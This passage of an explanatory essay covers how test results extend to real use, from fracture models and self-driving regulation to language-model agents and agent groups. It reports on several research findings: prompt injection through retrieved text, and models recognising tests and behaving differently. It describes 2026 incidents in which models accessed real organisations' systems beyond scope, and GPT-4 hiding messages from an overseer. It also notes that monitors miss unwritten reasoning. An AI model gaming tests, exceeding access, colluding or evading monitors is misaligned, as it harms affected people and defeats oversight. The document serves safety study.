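A thousand test runs with one version of the supply helper gave no information about the next version. The same problem arises whenever people rely on a model or system in untested conditions. Engineers describe this problem by comparing a model's *validation domain*, the range of conditions in which it has been checked against observations, with its *application domain*, the range in which people will use it.

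Many steels become brittle in the cold, so temperature matters to a fracture model. If engineers break steel plates at temperatures between 0 and 40 °C and the model predicts the results well, how far those results support using the model for a finished structure depends on the temperatures where it will stand.

| Temperatures in use | Overlap with the tests | Basis for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
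| 10 to 30 °C | Complete | Tests at higher and lower temperatures |
| −20 to 30 °C | Partial | Tests above freezing, and some other argument below it |
| −40 to −10 °C | None | Some other argument throughout |

The bowling ball from the first section belongs in the bottom row because the experimenters dropped it from at most 60 metres but wanted a prediction for 100 metres.

Complete overlap between test conditions and real use becomes rarer as more conditions matter. If ten conditions vary independently and tests cover 90 per cent of real cases on each one, only about 35 per cent of real cases fall within the tested range on all ten (0.9¹⁰). With twenty conditions, the share drops to about 12 per cent. The tested range may also contain gaps. For example, engineers could have tested cold plates and heavily loaded plates without ever testing a cold plate under a heavy load.

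### Model discrepancy away from the tests

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way of writing down how a model relates to data:

observation = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

x stands for the conditions, such as the height of a drop, and θ for the model's unknown parameters, such as the strength of gravity g. Noise is measurement error. The discrepancy, which was mostly air resistance in the falling-ball example, can differ at every x.

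The table shows why this causes trouble. It compares the gravity-only model of a falling basketball with one that includes air drag, calculated for a typical ball with a constant drag coefficient of 0.5.

| Height | Gravity-only model | Fall through air | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.43 s | 1.48 s | 0.05 s |
| 20 m | 2.02 s | 2.17 s | 0.15 s |
| 30 m | 2.47 s | 2.75 s | 0.28 s |
| 100 m | 4.52 s | 6.21 s | about 1.7 s |

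If the experimenters can test only the first three heights, they have to guess how the discrepancy changes at greater heights. A straight line through the values at 20 and 30 metres reaches 1.2 seconds at 100 metres, while a parabola through all three values reaches 2.0 seconds. With timing errors of 0.1 seconds, the experimenters can't tell from the three drops which curve is better.

The problem is worse if the experimenters don't know g. Setting g to 8.3 makes the gravity-only model agree with all three drops to within 0.1 seconds, but the fitted model then predicts 4.9 seconds from 100 metres, which is 1.3 seconds too short. The fitted value of g compensates for the missing air resistance in the three drops, and only a drop from much higher would expose the error.

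Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the discrepancy as an unknown smooth function, which lets them calculate how quickly a test loses its value. In the simplest version, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of s everywhere before any tests. After one exact measurement, the standard deviation at a distance d from the tested condition is

s × √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where ℓ describes how far one must go before the discrepancy can change substantially. If ℓ is 20 metres, the uncertainty is only 25 per cent of its original size at 5 metres from the test. It is back to 80 per cent at 20 metres, and at 70 metres the test has made practically no difference. To use the formula, an analyst needs a meaningful distance between conditions and a defensible value for ℓ.

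### Why physical laws allow some extrapolation

Szabó calls the range in which he trusts a model its *domain of calibration*. It depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the limits that the available data place on its calibrated parameters. The gravity-only model assumes there is no air, so a basketball falling from a tall tower is outside its domain however many short drops the experimenters have timed. He calls a modelling project progressive if the domain is growing and stagnant if it isn't.

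A law of physics can enlarge the domain. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the experimenters can add a drag term to the model and estimate its single coefficient from their short drops. The prediction for 100 metres then rests on a relationship that others have tested on many objects. Because drag depends on speed, the experimenters should compare the drops by speed rather than height. The basketball reaches about 18 metres per second in a 30-metre fall and 21 in a 100-metre fall, so the increase in speed is small even though the increase in height is large. The prediction can still be wrong, because the flow around a ball changes at a certain speed and the drag suddenly drops. If that speed lies between 18 and 21 metres per second, the short drops will not reveal it.

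*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that two properties of mechanical systems greatly reduce the testing they need. One is continuity, meaning that small changes in conditions usually produce small changes in results. The other is monotonicity, meaning that a result moves in one direction as a condition gets harder. A car that can stop before an obstacle from 80 kilometres per hour can also stop from 60, so nobody has to test 60. Ordinary software guarantees neither property, since changing one character in a file can make a program fail completely.

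*Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering* (Oberkampf, 2007) reports that, in Sandia's experience, even physics models are commonly inaccurate when extrapolated to a combination of interacting processes that no experiment has covered, such as a weapon in a fire. Oberkampf also warns against extrapolating the validation score itself. The 13 MPa gap between predicted and observed breaking stresses in the earlier plate example applied to those four plates in those conditions, and it could be twice as large in others.

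### How automated driving writes its domain down

The application domain of a self-driving car includes weather, roads and other drivers. Manufacturers describe it in an *operational design domain*, which states the conditions in which the system should work. For a small shuttle, these might be mapped roads in one town, in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 kilometres per hour. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to define this domain. The vehicle must recognise when it is reaching the domain's boundary and bring itself to a safe state.

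Inside the domain, testers choose scenarios. One of the most common is the cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a formula for the cut-ins that a car must survive without a collision:

time to collision > speed difference / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Times are in seconds and speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Testers can concentrate on cases near this limit, because a larger gap only makes the task easier.

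Testers also need to know how often difficult cases occur. A few numbers, mainly the speeds and the gap, describe a cut-in, and recordings of real traffic show how common each combination is. If one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, and the system fails on 2 per cent of the tight ones and on no others, then 10,000 cut-ins drawn at random would include about ten tight ones and probably no failures. Testers can instead simulate 10,000 tight cut-ins, see about 200 failures, and multiply that 2 per cent by one in 1,000 to get the real failure rate of one in 50,000 cut-ins.

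All of this depends on the simulator, so the EU regulation includes a credibility assessment for virtual tests. It examines what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, how well trained their users are, and whether they suit the domain. The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical tests. This establishes the environment link described in the first section. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving list the same five properties. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft global regulation that also relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service.

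Validating autonomous vehicles is still far from a solved problem. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 2019 industry report that listed major open problems in validating autonomous systems, and a 2025 update that found many of them unresolved. But driving has three advantages that language-model agents mostly lack: physical laws limit what can happen, a few numbers can describe each scenario, and traffic records show how often each scenario occurs.

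### Agents that choose their own inputs

A self-driving car's turns affect what it sees next, but its designers choose its sensors. An agent with search tools also chooses its sources. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea and decides which platforms to ask for more information. The system has to both find the gaps in its picture and fill them, so if it overlooks a gap, it won't request the report that would correct the mistake.

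An agent that chooses its own information sources can confound a controlled test. A team might run the system in clear weather and in fog to measure the effect of fog. If the agent consults satellites in one case and patrol boats in the other, the runs differ in both weather and information. A worse result in fog could come from the fog or from the choice of sources, and the team would need many repeated runs to tell which.

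Retrieved text is a further problem because a language model can read it as an instruction. A document may contain a sentence telling the agent to ignore its orders, and a filter that checks format and length will let the document through. An interface specification can list the acceptable inputs for an ordinary program, but Richard and colleagues point out that for an agent that reads whatever it finds, an acceptable format doesn't show that the content is safe.

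Long tasks also give an agent many chances to leave the tested conditions. If each step carries a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the agent will leave the validation domain within 50 steps in about 64 per cent of runs. Designers can reduce that figure by restricting the agent's tools and sources, much as the shuttle's designers exclude snow. Such restrictions would make Richard and colleagues' ship-watching agent less useful, because its purpose is to look in places nobody specified.

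### No agreed distance between situations

An engineer who knows the results at 20 and 30 °C can infer something about the result at 25 °C. Situations described in language have no comparable scale. "Send the fuel before the bridge is secure" and "Do not send the fuel before the bridge is secure" share almost all their words but give opposite orders. A French translation of the first shares almost no words with it but means the same thing.

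Software can measure how similar two texts are by converting each into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*, and calculating the distance between the lists. But different embedding models rank the same pairs differently, and none comes with evidence that a given agent will act alike on texts that are close together. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can no longer assume that two prompts that appear to belong to the same class will produce the same behaviour. Without a distance that tracks behaviour, testers have no meaningful d or ℓ to put into the discrepancy formula and can't say whether a new situation lies between two tested ones.

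A test team could check how widely its results hold without defining a distance between scenarios. It could group its scenarios by type, set aside those involving a port, predict their failure rate from the rest, and then run them. If the prediction fails, the team knows that its results don't extend even to a type of situation it had thought of. If such predictions succeed for several types, that is modest evidence that they will succeed for others of the same general kind. Because the team chose the types, the exercise can't show what will happen in a situation unlike any of them.

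### When a deployed agent changes its environment

The enemy who switched roads in the previous section was reacting to the convoy plan. People with no hostile intentions can invalidate a test in the same way. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcome they are about. An ordinary test measures a model's average error on data from some fixed distribution D. For a performative model, the distribution depends on the model in use:

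error in use = average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

θ now stands for the deployed model and z for a case it encounters. The test cases came from before deployment, when another model, or no model, was influencing them.

Suppose a supply agent publishes a forecast of the waiting time at a fuel depot. Before it starts, trucks wait 40 minutes on average, so it forecasts 40. Drivers see the short forecast and head for the depot. If the actual wait is 100 minutes minus half the forecast, they wait 80. The developers retrain the agent on the new data and it forecasts 80, which keeps drivers away and brings the wait down to 60. Further rounds of retraining give waits of 70, 65 and 67.5 minutes, and the forecast settles at about 67.

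Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining settles down like this if the data react weakly enough to the model. If each extra minute in the forecast changed the wait by more than a minute, the swings at the depot would grow with every round. Retraining can also settle on a worse outcome. The final forecast is accurate, but drivers wait 27 minutes longer than they did before anyone published forecasts.

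In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about the models governments used to compare policies. Economists had fitted those models to behaviour under past policies. But people form expectations about policy and act differently when it changes, so the fitted relationships may fail under the policy the government wants to assess. The Lucas critique led economists to build models from things that a policy change doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

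Developers of agents could also look for stable features. Trucks will hold the same amount of fuel whatever the agent forecasts, and a software limit on its permissions will keep working. Staff officers' responses to the agent's advice are much more likely to change. A test that replays last year's requests to a new agent therefore measures how it would have performed if nobody had changed their behavior in response to it.

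### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a physical material, a language model can often tell when it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

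The difficulty for assessors is easiest to see by splitting the failure rate in two. Let F₁ be the rate when the model suspects a test, F₀ the rate when it doesn't, and q the share of real tasks on which it suspects one. Then

failure rate in use = q × F₁ + (1 − q) × F₀

If q is small in real use, the result depends almost entirely on F₀. But if the model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, only 40 of a thousand test runs provide evidence about F₀. Even if none of those 40 fails, F₀ could still be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand runs without a failure would normally lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. The 40 runs are also unlikely to be a random sample, since they are probably the ones that looked least like tests.

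This calculation uses the most worrying interpretation of the 96 per cent. A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. It may also suspect tests just as often in real use, which would make q high there too. Or it may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, so that F₁ and F₀ are equal. The 96 per cent therefore shows that an assessor needs an additional argument before applying the test results to use, but not that the results were wrong.

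### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. In four cybersecurity tests, the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. They were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard for such tests.

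Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and reported three of these incidents in July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

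The incidents undermine one argument a developer can use to dismiss a model's harmful behavior in a simulation, that the model knew the situation wasn't real and would be more careful in the real world. This argument works only if the model can correctly judge whether it is in a simulation. These models acted on real systems while supposedly in a simulation, and a deployed agent could make the same mistake even if nobody misled it.

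Accounts differ on how much of the blame belongs to the false instructions. Stan's press report, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), treats the models as having simply believed what they were told. By contrast, Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problems to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

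A separate incident at the UK institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, supports the harsher reading. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

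In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. Newer models have behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing that they are being tested. Test scores alone can't settle that disagreement, because good scores would be expected in either case.

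### How much recognition changes behaviour

Researchers have counted several different things under the name of evaluation awareness, so the published figures vary enormously.

| What researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 96% |
| Evaluations that the model correctly identified | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% |
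| Audit records in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% |

The two figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS. *Evaluation Awareness* also reports that the model's predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72 per cent) but disclosed its awareness more often (11 per cent). The 43 per cent comes from Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the awareness affected the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model act better or worse.

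Some experiments have found that a model's awareness of being tested has a substantial effect on its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites similar work by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests. These results suggest that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

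*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they state that they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

Part of the conflict may come from relying on what models write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open models' statements with their internal activity. The study used 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in each model's internal activity. It then scored new prompts by how far their activity lay along that average difference. At each model's best layer, a real conversation scored higher than a test question more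 than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no written sign of awareness, and the internal scores barely correlated with the written signs. The real conversations and test questions also differed in style, which the internal scores may partly reflect.

Silent awareness, where a model recognises a test without saying so, can make a real effect look small. Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 tests but says so in only 23, and misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of the others. A researcher who sorts the runs by what the model wrote will put the other 777 recognised tests in the "unaware" group, along with the 200 it did not recognise. That group's misbehaviour rate will be about 6 per cent, so the 5-point difference will look like 1 point.

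The effect can also vary in direction. A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave more carefully than it would in use, while one that thinks its targets are simulated may behave more recklessly. An assessor therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a standard margin to every test result.

### Remedies and their limits

Testers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work. This helps until the agent's behaviour gets interesting and it does something the original worker didn't. The record then contains no reply, so the testers have to invent one, and the environment becomes artificial again.

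With access to a model's internals, researchers can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm this because they had created the difference themselves, whereas an assessor of an ordinary model doesn't know what its behaviour in use should look like. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments can damage a model, and one of their models returned empty answers. Even an undamaged model with altered internals is not quite the model that people will use.

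Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that a model's awareness of being tested makes evaluations weaker evidence and gets harder to detect as models improve. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to work within AI companies with the same access as employees, because testing only the finished model is too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo has an interest in this proposal, since it is trying to become such an evaluator. Evaluators would also need permission from the company they assess, which could make it harder for them to publish unfavorable findings.

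Developers can also train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage this. If the training works, it no longer matters whether a model recognizes a test. Checking that it works is harder, because it requires comparison runs in which the model is convinced nobody is testing it.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This is sensible after the 2026 incidents. It means that passing a test the model recognises as a test is only a weak reason to grant approval, though failing it is still a good reason to withhold approval.

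The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and argues that control should centre on staged deployment and live monitoring instead of tests before release. Observations from real use come from the application domain itself, which no laboratory test can match, but they arrive after the system has begun to affect people. Monitoring is also getting harder. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the UK institute's report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model can work out without writing. The UK institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that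 requires long reasoning.

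## From tested agents to communicating groups

Aircraft makers do most of their structural testing on parts because it is much cheaper than testing whole structures. They break many small samples of a material, called coupons, then fewer components, and finally perhaps a single full-size structure. *A probabilistic validation framework for structural models using sparse test data* (Estavoyer, Bartoli and colleagues, 2026) describes this test pyramid. Near the top, engineers may have only one or a few results for each design. They measure how much the material varies across coupons and use that to calculate how much the components will vary.

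As in the fracture tests, this works because the same equations apply at every level. Estavoyer and colleagues study a fuselage panel that can buckle under load. It has many layers of fibre-reinforced material, and there are far too many combinations of layer angles and thicknesses to test. But the buckling equation reduces them all to four numbers, so a test of one panel is also evidence about differently layered panels with similar numbers. (The published version leaves out the panel's stiffeners, and the team had yet to apply it to experimental data.)

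Richard and colleagues set out two conditions for reasoning from parts to a whole. Each part must behave in the assembly much as it did alone, and engineers must know how the parts affect one another. Suppose two rods hang side by side and share a load of 90 kilonewtons, and each broke at 70 kilonewtons in tests. If the rods are equally stiff, each carries 45. If one is twice as stiff as the other, it carries 60 and the other 30. An engineer can tell before construction that both designs will hold, because a rod's strength doesn't depend on its neighbour and the stiffnesses determine how the rods share the load. Physical couplings can still lead to mistakes, as the pins did for several teams in the 2014 Fracture Challenge, but an engineer who finds such a mistake can correct it in the model.

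### When the interface is a message

In ordinary software, designers fix the interface between two parts in advance, so testers can check both parts against it. The interface between two language-model agents is text that one writes during the run and the other interprets.

Suppose testers asked the planning assistant's supply helper hundreds of questions like "Can 40 trucks reach the port by Friday?" In the group, the coordinator might instead write, "Confirm that the port works for Friday, since the strike plan depends on it." If nobody tested the helper on requests that hint at the wanted answer, its test results may not hold in the group. The coupling between them is also unknown, because nobody specified what the coordinator would ask or how the helper would interpret the request.

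Standard message formats help only a little. A format can require every message to contain a date, but one agent may use it for the day the trucks leave and another for the day they arrive. Shared memory also makes the agents depend on each other in a way that is harder to see. If all four agents read the same notes, one wrong entry can skew all their outputs at once, and comparing the agents won't reveal the error.

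### Four ways a group can fail

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a group may make its members' existing failures more or less common, and may also fail in entirely new ways. Richard and colleagues describe four ways that tests of individual members miss such failures.

Sometimes nobody can trace the group's behaviour to a single agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that offered a biology textbook for $24 million because each kept adjusting its price to the other's. Suppose one program always charged 0.998 times its rival's price and the other 1.27 times. Either rule gives a reasonable price if the rival's price stays fixed. Together they raise the price by about 27 per cent a round, which takes a $100 book past $24 million in 53 rounds.

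Individually valid outputs can also contradict one another. The planning assistant's helpers might produce a feasible supply plan, a sound strike option and a well-aimed collection plan that assume different positions and timelines. For example, the supply plan could deliver fuel to a unit at a river crossing on Tuesday, while the strike plan has that unit leave on Monday. A tester who examined either plan alone would pass it. Richard and colleagues add that human staffs used to catch such clashes while coordinating with one another, and that this check disappears when the coordinating agent takes over.

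Errors can seem more credible as agents pass them on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

Hammond and colleagues measured a related effect. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether it could still answer ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was steady, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, so a test of one rewrite would still have found about 90 per cent correct. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and some of the prompts asked for humour, so current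 agents may lose much less. But small losses add up over a long chain, and the last reader sees a fluent article with no sign of which facts have changed.

Finally, the same agents can do well or badly depending on how work passes between them. Suppose three agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently. If they split a job into three parts that must all be right, the job fails about 14 per cent of the time. Adding a coordinator that catches 80 per cent of their errors reduces this to about 3 per cent. If all three instead do the whole job and vote, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Testing any one agent alone would give the same 5 per cent error rate in all three arrangements.

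The measurements of this effect are harder to interpret. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites reported error-amplification factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. It also shows that when n agents split a job, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. A factor of 17.2 would therefore need at least 18 agents, so the reported figure may measure something other than the group's failure rate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks and measured amplification from the text of the agents' runs. This measure had no detectable relation to performance once the analysis accounted for other factors. Extra coordination does clearly require more turns, with hybrid layouts needing 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

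### What researchers found in failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such failures. It covers 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, with failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent. Six experts read about 150 of the records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 94 per cent of the time, then labelled the full collection.

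About 44 per cent of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating steps or not noticing that they had finished. Another 32 per cent came from interactions between agents, and 24 per cent from poor checking of the result. In one run, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Single agents also repeat steps and miss the end of a task, so these percentages don't show how many of the failures resulted from agents working as a group. The models, from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation, are well behind current ones.

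The study's best evidence about organisation comes from changing how a group works while keeping the same underlying model. ChatDev is a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent, and adding a check against the task's overall objective raised it by 15.6 per cent. Many of the existing checks were superficial. For example, a chess program could pass because it compiled, without being tested against the rules of chess.

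### Conflict and collusion

ChatDev's agents are supposed to share a goal, and Hammond and colleagues call a failure to cooperate in that situation *miscoordination*. They use *conflict* for failures to cooperate between agents with different goals, and *collusion* for cooperation that people don't want.

Conflict can arise even if every agent serves its own user faithfully. Suppose two military units each have a supply agent, and both agents request the same ten trucks. Neither agent has information about how badly the other unit needs them. An agent that asks for more trucks gets a better deal if the other accepts, but is more likely to be refused, so the trucks may stand idle while both units wait. Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable agents won't necessarily solve such problems, because they arise from the agents' incentives, not a lack of ability.

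Hammond and colleagues' main example of collusion is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to keep prices high, although the evidence is the higher margins, not a record of an agreement. Testing one algorithm against last year's prices could not have revealed this, because recorded prices don't change in response to what the algorithm charges.

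Collusion would also undermine using some agents to supervise others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. The experimenters had asked GPT-4 to hide the messages, so the result is evidence of its ability to collude, not its inclination.

### Votes that share a fault

Reviewing agents that run on the same model may miss the same bad orders even without colluding, and voting has the same weakness. Suppose three agents vote on an answer and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

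3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose a shared fault, perhaps a map symbol that all three misread, strikes all of them 1 per cent of the time. Each voter is still wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, so in the remaining cases it errs separately about 4.04 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.0404² × 0.9596 + 0.0404³) ≈ 1.5%

If the voters always err together, voting does not reduce errors, and the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The table also shows the results for nine voters.

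| Relation between errors | Wrong majority, three voters | Wrong majority, nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| A shared fault strikes all voters 1% of the time | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Errors always coincide | 5% | 5% |

Adding six voters makes independent errors negligible but does not reduce errors from the shared fault. Testing each voter alone would show an error rate of 5 per cent in every row, so testers also have to measure how much the voters' errors overlap.

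Real models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, the errors of accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures.

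Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the overlap into a number of votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and the test deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different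 task, choosing the better of two responses.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often every model in a group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the questions, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. No vote or routing scheme that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. However, the 5.2 per cent is only 17 questions, and the answer key is more likely to be wrong on a question that every model misses.

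Using models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In their experiments with 15 models, pairing different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 on one method of reading the models' internal activity. Suppose both judges have an error rate of 20 per cent. The lower correlation then reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the more diverse partner is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the rate goes back up to 9.5 per cent and most of the benefit disappears. The measured benefit was similarly small, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and on a second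 method shared errors rose slightly. A more accurate judge may therefore be a better choice than a more different one.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, so it can only establish a minimum level of shared error.

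### How much of a result is noise

These effects are hard to measure in a group because groups vary so much between runs. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) repeated the same configuration of coding agents in two sessions and counted 31.4 messages per run in one and 2.0 in the other. In another comparison, teams of eight agents touched 18.0 files per run in one session and 4.3 in the other. Results were much more consistent when the task fixed how the agents coordinated, as in a chain where each agent builds on the previous one's work.

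Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how far such noise can distort a comparison. They compared two designs that let agents learn from a shared store of failed attempts with a version without sharing. The store is empty on the first attempt at each task, so sharing can't help then. Yet over 100 customer-service tasks, two equivalent set-ups differed by 10 percentage points in one round and by 0 in the next. The largest gap between any two designs was 18 points and was statistically significant, but in the second round it was 3 points in the opposite direction. With both rounds combined, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the equivalent set-ups ran from −2 to +12 points.

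Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten published gains from coordination, seven of which were smaller than 12 points. Those seven gains may still be real, because the ten results come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and even units of measurement. The noise also differed between settings, from about 0 on a small set of airline tasks to as much as 20 points with another model. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present the list as motivation, not a verdict. Richard and colleagues go further and cite it as evidence that the effects of these designs are smaller than the designs' own run-to-run variation, which Kaliyev and Maryanskyy did not measure.

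More runs can overcome the noise, but testers need many of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point improvement from a success rate of 50 per cent, they need 1,565 tasks for each design, or 1,003 if both designs attempt the same tasks. For a 10-point improvement, the numbers fall to 388 and 249. The public benchmark that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used has 114 tasks.

### Testing the whole group

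Testing the assembled group avoids having to infer its behaviour from that of its individual agents. If a group completes 300 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, whatever its agents wrote to one another. That result applies only to the same set of agents, with the same starting memory and connections, under the test conditions.

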